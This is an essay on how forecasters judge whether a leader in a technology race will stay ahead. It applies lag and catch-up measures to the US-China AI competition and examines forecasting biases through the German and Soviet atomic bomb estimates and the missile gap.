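# Assumptions of a lasting lead in technology races, and how forecasters should handle them

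## What counts as a lead, and what the assumption claims

A technology race is a contest between companies or countries to be the first to reach some capability, such as a working bomb, the fastest computer, or an AI system that can take over a given kind of work. The leader is the company or country with the most capable technology at a given time, a follower is one that is behind it, and the frontier is the highest capability that any of them has reached by then. Anyone who forecasts a race has to judge how long the leader will stay ahead. Many forecasters never address this openly and instead make the lasting-lead assumption, which is the belief, often unstated, that the current leader will still lead when it matters.

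The size of a lead can mean the current gap or the time the follower would need to catch up if the leader stopped. Someone who says that China is six months behind in AI and someone who says that it is a year from catching up can therefore both be right. *How to pace the US frontier*, a policy proposal published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates both. It puts the American lead that summer at about four to eight months, and estimates that China would need roughly a year to draw level if American developers halted. The group's reason is that much Chinese progress comes from American work. Chinese developers use algorithms that Americans discovered, and they practise distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. If the Americans stopped, there would be less and less left to borrow, and Chinese developers would have to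 cover more of the remaining distance through their own research.

### Gap, lag and catch-up time

To distinguish the quantities, suppose a leader and a follower each release a model every three months, and a test gives every model a score.

| Month | Leader's best score | Follower's best score |
|---|---|---|
| January | 100 | 92 |
| April | 104 | 96 |
| July | 108 | 100 |
| October | 112 | 104 |

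The capability gap is the distance between leader and follower on the scale. In October it is 112 minus 104, or 8 points. The lag is the time since the leader was at the follower's current level. The follower is at 104 in October and the leader was at 104 in April, so the lag is six months.

Catch-up time is the time the follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped now. The table doesn't give it, because the same scores are consistent with different catch-up times. If the follower keeps adding 4 points a quarter, it reaches 112 in six months, and catch-up time equals the lag. But half of those 4 points might come from diffusion, which is the progress the follower makes by drawing on the leader's knowledge through publication, imitation, hiring, copying or theft. If that half disappeared once the leader stopped, the follower would add 2 points a quarter and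 need a year. (In practice diffusion would fade gradually as the gap closed. The formula comes later, with the mechanics of catching up.) A follower that found a way to double its pace would need only three months.

The gap can also grow while the lag stays the same, as happens when the frontier jumps suddenly. If the leader reached 116 in October instead of 112, the gap would grow from 8 points to 12, but the lag would still be six months, because the leader still passed 104 in April.

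A lag is an observation because both of its ends lie in the past. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measures it with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score estimated from many benchmarks. For each day, Epoch takes the best Chinese model and counts back to the last day on which the leading American model scored the same or lower, treating scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months, with a low of four and a high of 14. The lag grows by a day every day until a new Chinese model shortens it, which explains the high. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and no Chinese model surpassed its score until May 2024.

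Observations have errors too, partly because new models come out at intervals rather than continuously. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) examined the lag of Kimi-K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026. Its estimated ECI score of 155.5 fell between those of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4-Pro. The lag is 5.3 months counting from the weaker of the two, 4.4 months counting from the stronger, and 6.1 months using a smooth trend line fitted to each country's best releases. Public scores also measure only the gap between published models, which may differ from the gap inside the laboratories. For example, Anthropic's staff had been able to use a version of Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it in April 2026.

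Catch-up time is a forecast, and it is much more uncertain than the lag. As scaling01 points out, it depends on assumptions about compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that a developer runs), about talent, and about how much each new AI model speeds up work on the next. Extending the Chinese trend line to 161, the estimated score of Mythos Preview, gave a crossing date of March 2027, with a 90 percent band from late December 2026 to mid-June 2027. That band is nearly six months wide, while the bracket for the lag was less than one month wide, though the bracket didn't allow for error in Kimi-K3's score.

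scaling01 reports a forward-looking gap of 11 months, but counts it from the release of Mythos Preview. Counted from the release of Kimi-K3, the gap is a little under eight months. Neither number is quite a catch-up time in the sense used here, because the trend line extends the pace that Chinese developers kept while the American frontier was moving and they could learn from it.

Catch-up time can shrink even while the capability gap stays fixed. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) modelled a leader and a follower, six months apart, who agree to stop improving their AI models but keep adding chips. If the follower secretly resumes work at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to reach the frozen frontier. After a year of pause it needs 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. In another version, Gan kept the six-month lag but gave the follower as much compute as the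 leader, and the starting figure fell from 12 months to 4.4. These results come from an illustrative scenario and don't measure any actual country. Gan also took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, so the model is not independent evidence for either. It does show that the same six-month lag can go with very different catch-up times.

### Four claims in one sentence

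Someone who says "America is ahead in AI" is usually making several claims, about who is ahead, by how much, for how long, and whether being ahead at the decisive moment matters. People who disagree about the statement often disagree about only one of these, and it helps to find out which.

Who is ahead depends on the measure. Epoch AI reported, with data to December 2025, that every model at the frontier of the ECI since 2023 has been American. Yet Business Today (2026) quotes Stanford University's 2026 AI Index report as finding that American and Chinese models "have traded the lead multiple times since early 2025". The two organisations measure performance differently, so both can be right, and anyone who cites either should name the measure. Who is ahead also depends on the race, because a country could trail in developing the most capable models and still do well at putting AI to use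 across its economy. In written testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Kyle Chan put China's top models several months or more behind the American frontier. He also argued that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can match people at most intellectual work, but want to spread AI through manufacturing, healthcare, government services and other sectors.

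A lead can be measured as a gap in performance or as a lag in time, and converting one to the other requires a pace of progress. The Stanford report describes the performance gap as "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model 2.7 percent ahead as of March 2026. Epoch's figure of seven months is a lag, so neither figure can be used on its own to correct the other.

A lead ends with a lead change, the replacement of one leader by another. How often that happens depends on whether the leader is a model, a developer or a country. By Epoch AI's count, GPT-4 topped the ECI for roughly a year, and the next-longest stay, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, a news report on the same data, the top position has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median model held it for about seven weeks. The leading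 country on that index did not change during the years that Epoch's comparison of countries covers. The number of lead changes between developers falls somewhere between, since a company that replaces its own best model changes the leading model but not the leading developer. So "the top model is usually replaced within two months" and "the American lead has lasted for years" are both fair readings of the same index.

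Whether it matters who leads is a separate dispute. Anthropic, in an essay on two scenarios for 2028, holds that democracies must lead in AI because the leaders can shape the rules and norms that govern it. The legal scholars Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, argue that the contest with China is not a race and is not worth competing in. Evidence about lags cannot settle this dispute, because even a perfect forecast of the next five years of model scores would not show what the winner gains.

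The lasting-lead assumption is only about how long a lead lasts, so even a small lead can satisfy it. By Epoch's figures, the American lead was at times only four months, but the United States stayed ahead.

### A rival's lead and one's own

The assumption is that one side, either a feared rival or one's own, is ahead and will stay ahead. Many of the scientists who pressed for an American atomic bomb during the Second World War made this assumption about Germany.

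The own-side form is common in American writing about AI, and its better versions state their conditions. In an essay on why America wins, the AI Futures Project expected China to be only three to six months behind, even though America had five times the compute. It said the outcome also depends on how much compute a single project commands. Google, probably the American company with the most chips, had about 15 percent of the world's advanced compute, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek had barely 1 percent. The group thought China could catch up or even lead if it concentrated its chips better than the United States did. Anthropic states a different kind of condition, describing the task as largely to "avoid squandering our advantage". On that view, the lead lasts unless the leader squanders it, and the follower's own efforts matter rather little. That may be correct, but it is a forecast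 and needs the same support as any other.

Overconfidence can enter either form in two ways. The first is to set a probability too high, such as giving a 95 percent chance that the rival, or the home side, will still lead in three years when the evidence supports only 65. The second is to make a range of dates too narrow. An analyst who fears a rival writes that it will have the weapon in two to three years, when anything from two to ten is plausible. An analyst who trusts the home side writes that the follower will need ten to twelve years, and leaves out the chance that it will need only four. Announcing too early that a follower has caught up, or is about to, is the same kind of error, but the overconfidence is about the lead ending rather than lasting.

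One wrong forecast does not prove overconfidence, since events with a 5 percent chance sometimes happen. The test is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70 percent of the events given a 70 percent chance happen, and about 90 percent of the 90 percent ranges for dates contain the true date. An overconfident forecaster's ranges contain it less often. Checking calibration takes many forecasts that are each definite enough to score, so an unstated assumption never gets scored.

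### Dates, base rates and hazard rates

An AI timeline forecast gives a date, or a set of probabilities spread over dates, for some milestone in AI. One such milestone is the Automated Coder, which the AI Futures Project defines as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than give up using AI. In August 2026, the group's members had median dates ranging from 2027 to 2030. (A forecaster's median is the date they think the milestone is equally likely to arrive before or after.) These forecasts usually concern the first-arrival date, when any developer first reaches the milestone. They don't specify which developer that will be, and this is where people tend to make unexamined assumptions about the current leader.

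To examine the assumption, forecasters often start from a base rate, which is how often something happened in a set of comparable cases. That set is called the reference class, and most of the argument is about which one to use. No model that has topped the ECI since GPT-4 lost first place has stayed there for a year, so a forecaster who uses those models as the reference class will give the current top model little chance of doing so. If the class is countries instead, the United States has led without a break since 2023. That suggests that leads last, but one unbroken lead is very little evidence of how often such leads end.

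A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a lead ends, given that it has not ended yet. Gan applies a hazard rate to a different event, an AI catastrophe, and calculates that a hazard of 1 percent a month gives a probability of about 11 percent over a year. If a lead had a constant hazard of 2 percent a month, a number chosen only for illustration, it would have a 62 percent chance of lasting two years and a 43 percent chance of lasting three and a half.

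The length of the wait therefore matters. In a quarterly update in 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, had moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. A revision like that shortens the time a present lead has to last by about a year and a half, without any action by the leader or the follower.

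## How people come to believe that a leader will stay ahead

A belief in a long lead often begins with a public event, such as a weapons test, a rocket launch or the release of an AI model. Outsiders can't see how far the other competitors have got, so they guess from things they can count, such as scientists, factories or chips, and assume the recent trend will continue. Then an institution, such as an intelligence agency or a newspaper, adopts the estimate and repeats it until people treat it as fact. Each step introduces its own error. The evidence on these errors comes mostly from marketing, growth economics and psychology, so it can show that an error is common, but not how large it is among people who forecast AI.

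### Mistaking a first success for a lasting lead

In the 1960s the magazine Financial World called Howard Johnson's a "pioneer in restaurant franchising" and its industry's "most fabulous success story". A reader today would guess that these phrases described McDonald's. Golder and Tellis (1993) use the example in *Pioneer Advantage* to explain their method. They studied how often the first company to sell a new kind of product remains the market leader, using articles and books written close to the events, before anyone knew who would win.

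One study covered about 500 brands in 50 product categories, with full data on the pioneers in 36. Of those pioneers, 17 (47 percent) had failed, meaning they no longer sold the product under their original brand name. Only four (11 percent) still led their market. In the 16 categories that began after the Second World War, the median pioneer led for five years. The mean was 12 years because a few pioneers led for much longer.

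Earlier surveys had been much more favorable to pioneers, finding that almost half of them led their markets. The main database behind those surveys had survivorship bias, because it covered only companies that still existed. It also relied on one informant per business to say whether the business had been "one of the pioneers", and 52 percent said yes. In Golder and Tellis's data, pioneers held 10 percent of their market on average if failed pioneers count as zero, and 19 percent if they are left out. The earlier studies had found about 30 percent, and Golder and Tellis think that most of the remaining difference comes from successful latecomers who were counted as pioneers.

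A critic quoted in the Los Angeles Times (1996) thought the 47 percent failure rate was too high, because many start-ups disappear by selling themselves at a profit. That is a fair objection to the word "failed", but it doesn't change the 11 percent figure for market leaders, because a pioneer that disappeared through a sale is not leading the market.

In the same study, Golder and Tellis also looked separately at "early leaders", the companies with the largest market share when sales of the product first took off. These companies had entered the market 13 years after the pioneer on average, and 53 percent of them still led. So an established lead lasted in about half the categories, while the advantage of having been first rarely lasted. At the time of a first success, it is hard to tell whether a company has an established lead or only the advantage of having been first.

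Market share in soap or cameras is also very different from technical capability. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage*, another study of 36 product categories, is slightly more relevant to technology races because it measured how much later entrants gained from newer technology. Pioneers had smaller market shares and failed more often where later entrants gained more.

### Filling in what the rival hides

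After the visible event, observers often have little information about what everyone else has. Some formal models of technology races assume that each side knows the other's research capability. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, think this is unlikely in real races, and point to the secrecy around the American atomic bomb project and the Soviet biological weapons programme. Capability may be even harder to judge in software. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, cites the AI expert Missy Cummings's point that a country can fake advances in AI fairly easily, and that its rivals may then spend heavily to copy something that doesn't exist.

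When people don't know what a rival is doing, the easiest assumption is that the rival reasons as they do, which intelligence analysts call mirror-imaging. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Soviet biologists gave the risk that the United States would catch up as a reason to put speed before safety. But President Nixon had renounced American biological weapons in 1969. Mirror-imaging leads people to overestimate a rival's effort when only their own side is racing, and to underestimate it when only the rival is. If Kyle Chan is right that Chinese policymakers care more about spreading AI through the economy than about AGI, Americans who assume that Beijing is racing to AGI because American laboratories are doing so are making the same mistake as the Soviet biologists.

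People who don't know a rival's plans may also infer them from its character. *Hawkish Biases* (Kahneman and Renshon, 2009) argues that almost all the known errors of human judgement favour hawkish conclusions, meaning more suspicion and less willingness to compromise than an objective observer would think appropriate. One of these errors is the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain what others do by their character and neglect their circumstances. In the classic experiment, people read essays for or against Fidel Castro and then estimated what each writer really believed. Their estimates were almost the same when they knew that the writer had been told which side to argue. In another experiment, players who spent several minutes imagining the others' motives and strategies became more suspicious of them. The same may happen to analysts who study a rival.

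This error concerns a rival's hostile intentions rather than its capabilities. It leads to a belief about a lead only if people also assume that a rival who wants the weapon must be building it, and that a rival who is building it must be making progress.

In worst-case planning, people skip over those assumptions. Kahneman and Renshon trace its appeal to pseudo-certainty, which means treating something as certain when it is certain only if an uncertain event happens first. Their example is a game with a 75 percent chance of ending at once with nothing. Players who get past that stage receive either a sure $30 or an 80 percent chance of $45, and they must choose before the game starts. When asked, 74 percent of people took the "sure" $30. But counting the first stage, the choice is between a 25 percent chance of $30 and a 20 percent chance of $45, and when it was presented that way, 58 percent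 preferred the chance of $45.

For a technology race the calculation looks like this:

P(rival gets there first) = P(rival is trying) × P(rival gets there first, if it is trying)

If there is a 30 percent chance that the rival is running a crash programme, and a 70 percent chance that such a programme would win, then the rival has a 21 percent chance of winning, assuming it has no chance without the programme. Someone who starts by supposing that the programme exists, and then forgets that this was only a supposition, will put the chance at 70 percent.

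### Guessing from inputs

Inputs are easier to observe than results, so analysts compare budgets, researchers and chips. For example, the same Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article that warns against false races also infers an American lead in AI from semiconductors, influential research and talent. The inference may well be right, but it depends on an assumption about how reliably inputs turn into results.

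Emery-Xu and colleagues have a parameter for exactly this, which they call decisiveness. In their model, the chance that side *i* beats side *j* is

P(i wins) = e^(m·kᵢ) / (e^(m·kᵢ) + e^(m·kⱼ))

where *k* is a side's performance in the race and *m* is decisiveness. Performance is research capability, which the model treats as fixed by things like GDP or military spending, minus whatever the side gives up for safety. Suppose one side is ahead by one unit of performance. With *m* at 0.5 it wins 62 percent of the time, with *m* at 1 it wins 73 percent, and with *m* at 3 it wins 95. (The values are only for illustration.) The authors expect *m* to be high when the new technology is a version of an existing one, and low when researchers must search through many ideas to find one that works. Someone who reads the winner straight off a table of inputs has assumed a very high *m*, usually without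 noticing. The AI Futures Project's figures for AI, with five times the compute on the American side and a Chinese lag of three to six months, also show that a large ratio of inputs can go with a modest lead in time.

People who compare inputs also tend to know their own side's strengths best. Kahneman and Renshon describe several "positive illusions" that follow from this one-sided attention. Founders of small businesses typically put their chance of success at 80 percent or more, although about a third of small businesses succeed. They seem to overestimate their chances partly because they give too little thought to how good their competitors are. Another is the illusion of control, in which each side believes that the outcome depends mostly on its own actions, even when it depends just as much on its competitor's. The view that America will keep its lead in AI unless America squanders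 it may be true, but the illusion of control would also lead people to believe it.

Worst-case thinking and errors about a rival's intentions lead people to overrate the rival, and positive illusions lead them to overrate their own side. A person can easily make both mistakes, believing that the rival is racing as fast as it can to dominate and that their own side will win if it tries. In a war game that Kahneman and Renshon cite, players ranked themselves against the others before they began. They were generally too optimistic, especially those who later attacked without provocation, although the effect was statistically significant only for men.

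The basic experiments didn't involve international conflict, and Kahneman and Renshon offer the biases as hypotheses to check against what decision makers believed at the time. They also concede that suspicion is sometimes correct, and wish that more politicians in the 1930s had attributed Hitler's conduct to Hitler himself.

### Extending the trend

Once people have estimated where each side stands, the simplest forecast is that both will continue at their recent pace. Pritchett and Summers (2014), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, tested this assumption on national economies. They used correlations to measure how well a country's growth in income per person in one decade predicted its growth in a later decade, with data on up to 142 countries. A correlation of 1 would mean that growth in one decade predicts growth in the other perfectly, and 0 would mean no linear relation.

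| Decades compared | Correlation of growth rates |
|---|---|
| 1950s and 1960s | 0.36 |
| 1960s and 1970s | 0.34 |
| 1970s and 1980s | 0.34 |
| 1980s and 1990s | 0.36 |
| 1990s and 2000s | 0.24 |
| 1960s and 1990s | 0.15 |
| 1970s and 2000s | −0.02 |

This is regression to the mean. An extreme result usually owes something to temporary causes, and when those pass the next result lies closer to the average. In the data, a country kept only about 0.3 of its distance from average growth into the next decade:

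expected growth = average growth + 0.3 × (current growth − average growth)

Suppose average growth is 2 percent and a country is growing at 9 percent. If 0.3 of the difference carries over to the next decade, its expected growth in that decade is about 4.1 percent. A straight-line forecast uses 1 instead of 0.3, which gives 9 percent.

Professional forecasters allow for some slowdown, but too little. Pritchett and Summers compared the International Monetary Fund's forecasts for 185 countries with those countries' growth over the previous ten years. Each extra percentage point of past growth went with an extra 0.48 points of forecast growth, but in the historical data for similar periods it went with only 0.26 points of later growth. They note, in the optimists' favor, that booms lasted better than slumps, with coefficients of 0.44 and 0.07. Even at 0.44, they would expect China to grow at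 roughly 5 percent a year over the next decade, down from more than 9.

A leader whose growth slows to the average stops adding to its lead but keeps the distance it has already gained. Leads therefore need not disappear as quickly as fast growth does. Pritchett and Summers themselves think that a country's lasting features affect its level of income more than its growth.

The same holds for a follower that is catching up fast. Suppose it is 8 points behind on some index and gains 1 point on the leader every quarter. If that pace continues, it draws level in two years. If it keeps only 0.3 of its extra pace, it needs almost seven. (The 0.3 comes from decades of national growth, so it should not be used in an AI forecast.) Paul Samuelson made this kind of error in his economics textbook in 1961, when he gave the Soviet Union a substantial chance of overtaking the American economy by the 1980s.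 Extending a trend can therefore overrate whichever side has done better recently, whether that is the leader or the follower.

Extending a past growth rate sometimes gives an accurate forecast. Someone who took Denmark's income per person in 1910 and extended its growth rate would have predicted the 2010 figure to within about 1 percent. Pritchett and Summers reply that Denmark was growing at close to the average rate, so extending its growth rate and assuming regression to the mean gave nearly the same answer. The example also reflects some survivorship bias, since people cite Denmark rather than Argentina, which was about as rich as France or Germany in 1890 but later fell behind.

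### Narrow ranges, often repeated

A forecaster can extend a trend sensibly and still be far too sure of the result. Psychologists call this overprecision, and it shows in ranges that are too narrow and probabilities that are too extreme. Pritchett and Summers's central forecast was that China's economy would grow 3.9 percent a year over two decades, with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. A range of about two standard errors either way runs from under 1 percent to about 7 percent. At 2 percent a year, the economy would reach about $14 trillion in 2033, and at 7 percent, about $36 trillion. Pritchett and Summers argue that most published forecasts and scenarios considered a much smaller range of outcomes.

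National security officials, who assess rivals for a living, have been overconfident when giving high probabilities. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman collected more than 60,000 judgements from officials of over forty NATO allies and partners for *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025). The officials estimated the chance that statements about the present or future state of the world were true, such as that Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by a certain date. Statements they gave a 90 percent chance were true only about 60 percent of the time, according to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025).

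Dartmouth reports that civilians and soldiers, men and women, and Americans and others all showed the same bias. The officials were also especially prone to believing false statements. If that carries over to technology races, they will be too ready to believe claims such as "the rival has a working programme", though the questions covered far more than technology. Two minutes of training significantly improved the officials' judgements.

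Institutions may not correct the errors of their members. In *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (2022), Joshua Kertzer and three colleagues ran three large experiments and found groups just as susceptible to several hawkish biases as individuals. The biases they tested included taking risks to avoid losses and valuing an offer less because it comes from an adversary. Carly Wayne, one of the four, told the Harvard Gazette in *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022) that the work challenges the idea of groups as a panacea. Estimating a rival's technology is a different task, so this is only indirect evidence that agencies overestimate leads.

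Repetition can mislead people even if nobody in the institution is biased. A reader who sees the AI Futures Project's six-month lag, then the same figure in Li Gan's model, and then again in a newspaper that cites one of them, may think three sources agree when there is only one estimate. Institutions can also leave out doubts as they pass an estimate along. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists recounts that dissent from the Army and Navy was sidelined during the American "missile gap" scare of the late 1950s.

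### Cautious plans and honest probabilities

If underrating a rival would do far more harm than overrating it, a government should prepare for a strong rival even when it thinks the rival is probably weak. The Bulletin article concedes this in its own main example. It says American scientists were mistaken about the German atomic bomb but, given the limited intelligence they had in 1942, "surely right" to sprint for one of their own.

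The reply is correct, and it doesn't require forecasters to exaggerate the chance that a rival leads. Suppose preparing costs 10, being unprepared for a rival who turns out to lead costs 100, and preparing would prevent that whole loss. Preparing is then worthwhile whenever the chance that the rival leads is above 10 percent. A forecaster who believes the chance is 20 percent can report 20 percent, and the government should prepare.

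Now suppose that the forecaster reports 60 percent to be on the safe side. This doesn't change the decision to prepare, but governments use one forecast for many decisions, and the exaggeration can change others. Suppose the government must next decide whether to skip safety tests in order to go faster. Skipping them adds 40 in expected damage from accidents, and the extra speed averts a further loss of 100 if the rival really leads, so skipping them is worthwhile only if the probability that the rival leads is above 40 percent. The government would keep the tests at the honest estimate of 20 percent, but it drops them because the forecaster, trying to be cautious, reported 60 percent.

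Forecasters who fear that nobody will act on a 20 percent chance should argue openly about the costs rather than exaggerate the probability. Exaggerating can help them be heard, since Kahneman and Renshon observe that claims of certainty persuade people in a way that mere probabilities don't. But a politician who sees only an exaggerated "60 percent" may add a safety margin to a number that already contains one. A politician who sees "20 percent" next to "and it would be a catastrophe" can weigh the two.

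## Three estimates that proved wrong: the atomic bomb, the missile gap and Japan's computers

The atomic bomb, the missile gap and Japan's computers are probably the best-known cases of people misjudging a technology race. Governments have since declassified many of the secret estimates behind the first two, so we can compare what analysts wrote at the time with what the rival had. During the Second World War, Allied scientists overestimated Germany's progress on the bomb, and a few years later American analysts underestimated the Soviet Union's.

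### The German atomic bomb

The fear of a German bomb was reasonable. Two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, split the uranium atom in December 1938. Germany also had Werner Heisenberg, one of the leading physicists, and it had gained the uranium mines at Joachimsthal by seizing Czechoslovakia. The scientists who pressed for an American bomb, several of them refugees from Hitler, knew all this but had almost no information about what Germany was doing with these resources. They inferred that Germany had a bomb programme because it had the means to run one.

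Germany had a research programme but decided in 1942 not to expand it into a full effort to build a bomb. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists dates the decision to June and attributes it to Hitler. Albert Speer, who ran German armaments, and the physicists expected a bomb to take three to four years, too late to affect the war, and other weapons needed the raw materials and workers. Their forecast was reasonable, since even the Americans, with far more money and people, did not test their first bomb until July 1945, three years later.

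The Allies learned of their mistake in late 1944, when an American intelligence mission called Alsos followed the army into Strasbourg and found a German physicist's papers, which described research at an early stage. The 1942 decision and the state of German reactor work are hard to reconcile with a passing remark by Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, that Heisenberg was on the verge of building a bomb when the Americans captured him. The last German experimental reactor never reached a self-sustaining chain reaction, which American physicists had achieved in December 1942.

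The Allies wrongly believed that Germany was trying to build an atomic bomb. They took more than two years to find out otherwise, partly because a decision not to build something leaves very little evidence.

### The Soviet atomic bomb

After the war American analysts made the opposite mistake and expected their country's monopoly to last longer than it did. In October 1946 the Office of Reports and Estimates, which joined the new CIA the following year, wrote that the Soviet Union would probably produce a bomb between 1950 and 1953. In December 1947 its analysts doubted there would be a bomb before 1953 and were almost certain there would be none before 1951. In July 1948 the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, sent President Truman a memorandum, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), giving mid-1950 as the earliest "remotely possible" date and mid-1953 as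 the most probable. The office repeated those dates on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested a bomb in Kazakhstan.

Hillenkoetter had expected the wait to last about five years, but it lasted 13 months. As Steury points out, three years of analysis had made the estimates more precise but less accurate. The 1946 estimate was closer, with a range that began only a few months after the true date.

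The analysts' main argument was about uranium. The United States controlled nearly all the known high-grade ore, which is at least half uranium, while the Soviet Union had to use ore that was often only 1 or 2 percent uranium. The Americans and British had also secured the foreign supplies and restricted exports of equipment. The CIA's figures for Soviet reserves came from prewar geological surveys, which its analysts, most of them scientists by training, trusted more than reports from spies. But the analysts didn't know that by 1946 the Soviets were mining usable ore in the Urals.

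Evidence soon contradicted the surveys. From December 1946 a chemical engineer at Bitterfeld, in eastern Germany, reported that his plant was making very pure calcium, a metal used to separate uranium from its ore. The plant was shipping 30 tons a month, while the entire United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year. Shipping papers from 1947 showed three rail wagons of it leaving for a uranium plant near Moscow. The analysts calculated that the plant's monthly 30 tons could yield up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. In June 1947 they concluded that the Soviets seemed to be building two large reactors, but noted that the estimated reserves could not support a project of that size. They trusted the reserve estimate, which was wrong, and decided that the programme was going badly.

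In the same report, the analysts worked out a worst case in which the Soviets had just started a very small reactor, like the one the Americans had started in December 1942, and then moved at the American pace. The Americans had needed about 31 months to get from that reactor to a bomb. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gives January 1950, which the analysts called the "absolute lower limit". The pace they assumed was almost exactly right, but the first Soviet reactor had started in December 1946, about five months earlier than they assumed. The bomb followed 32 months later, closer to the worst-case date than to any date they called probable.

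American analysts had very few sources inside the Soviet Union to correct them. By March 1948 the CIA's field officers were reporting that no useful scientific information was coming out of the country, and analysts were following German scientists there through their censored letters home. The few facts they got were easy to misread. Hillenkoetter told Truman that the lack of progress had seriously disturbed the highest Soviet authority in the summer of 1947, which made a long delay seem more likely. In another estimate from those years, which the National Security Archive has put online, analysts reported signs that the Soviets had finished a plant for extracting plutonium, but added that they might have built it before they had anything to extract, since the Americans had done the same during the war.

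Espionage was the other large omission. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American bomb, and other agents had given Moscow its design, which the first Soviet bomb followed closely. According to Steury, the CIA's analysts still believed in July 1950 that the Soviets had gained nothing from spying on the American project. He adds that the Soviets had published American accounts, captured German scientists, and the knowledge that a bomb would work. The analysts made little allowance for all this diffusion when they used the American timetable. Espionage does not account for their error about ore, though, because spies couldn't supply uranium.

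The United States discovered its error by detecting radioactivity in the air. *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* (Burr, 2019) describes an interim detection network that was running routinely by spring 1949. Burr recounts that on 9 September, Hillenkoetter gave Truman a report of abnormal radioactivity over the northern Pacific. The report's first hypothesis was an atomic explosion in Asia. The United States learned of the bomb within two weeks of the test, but had no warning before it.

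### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Many Americans believed that the Soviets would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States, and called the difference the missile gap.

The official numbers came from National Intelligence Estimates, which the CIA drafted and the other intelligence agencies approved or dissented from in writing. The first number was the highest. In December 1957, according to the CIA's internal *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), analysts wrote that the Soviets could have 500 operational ICBMs between mid-1960 and mid-1961. The table compares later estimates with what the Soviets deployed. From 1960 on, the figures count either missiles on launchers or the launchers.

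| Date of estimate | Mid-1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1958 (capacity only) | 100 during 1960 | 500 during 1961, or 1962 at the latest | | |
| February 1960 | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| August 1960 (lowest and highest agency) | a few to 35 | about 50 to 200 | | 200 to 700 |
| June 1961 | | 50–100 | 100–200 | 150–300 |
| September 1961 | | 10–25 (in September) | | 75–125 |
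| **Deployed** | **4** | **4** | **38** | **91** |

The last row comes from the CIA's later analysis of the whole Soviet programme, which *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird) reprints along with much of the declassified record. The missile gap was in America's favour by 1961 and probably as early as 1959.

The ranges were much too narrow as well as too high. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (February 1960) estimated that the Soviet force in mid-1961 would number 140 to 200, but the true number was 4. Some agencies favoured the low end of the range and some the high end, and all agreed that more than 200 was unlikely.

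In their corrected estimate of September 1961, analysts put the number of Soviet ICBMs at 10 to 25. A popular version of the story wrongly gives that estimate as exactly four, a figure that came later. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists repeats this error, following the memoir of Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear planning at the time.

#### What the Soviets could build and what they meant to build

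In the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* of August 1958, analysts wrote that the Soviet Union had the industrial capacity to field 100 ICBMs in 1960 and 500 one or two years later. A footnote explained that they had chosen these numbers arbitrarily to illustrate capacity, not to estimate what the Soviets would want or have. They also acknowledged having no direct evidence of preparations for production or deployment. The numbers were an upper limit, which is easy to mistake for a forecast when no other number is given. In early 1959, the CIA (1959) gave the date for 500 missiles as probably 1962 and possibly 1961.

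Politicians then compared this ceiling with the number of missiles the United States planned to build. The secretary of defense, Neil McElroy, testified in 1959 that the Soviets could soon have three times as many. His successor, Thomas Gates, told Congress in January 1960 that there was no gap, because intelligence estimates were now based on what the Soviets intended to do rather than what they could do. This looked to Senator Lyndon Johnson and others like changing the standard to get a better answer, and they questioned the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, for most of a day.

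Gates was right that a forecast must consider intentions, but the analysts had no evidence of Soviet intentions either. They calculated how many missiles it would take to destroy American bomber bases and other targets, and treated the result as a clue to what Soviet planners would want. They conceded in the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (June 1961) that they had to use American criteria for which targets mattered and how much damage was enough. This was mirror-imaging, and it put the intended Soviet force at hundreds of missiles too.

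The Soviet leaders had decided, probably in 1958, to deploy very few of their first ICBMs. The missile was reliable but enormous. It needed railways and heavy equipment at every site, and its fuel could not stay in the tanks for long. The leaders preferred to wait for a smaller missile. Meanwhile they kept testing the first one, and the CIA's analysts took the tests as the best available evidence that the Soviets meant to deploy it widely.

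Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the mistake. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs, and a CIA paper that June accepted this as fact. Two years later the CIA had a secret source's report that senior Soviet officers called claims of hundreds of missiles "idle talk", and the June 1961 estimate included it in a footnote.

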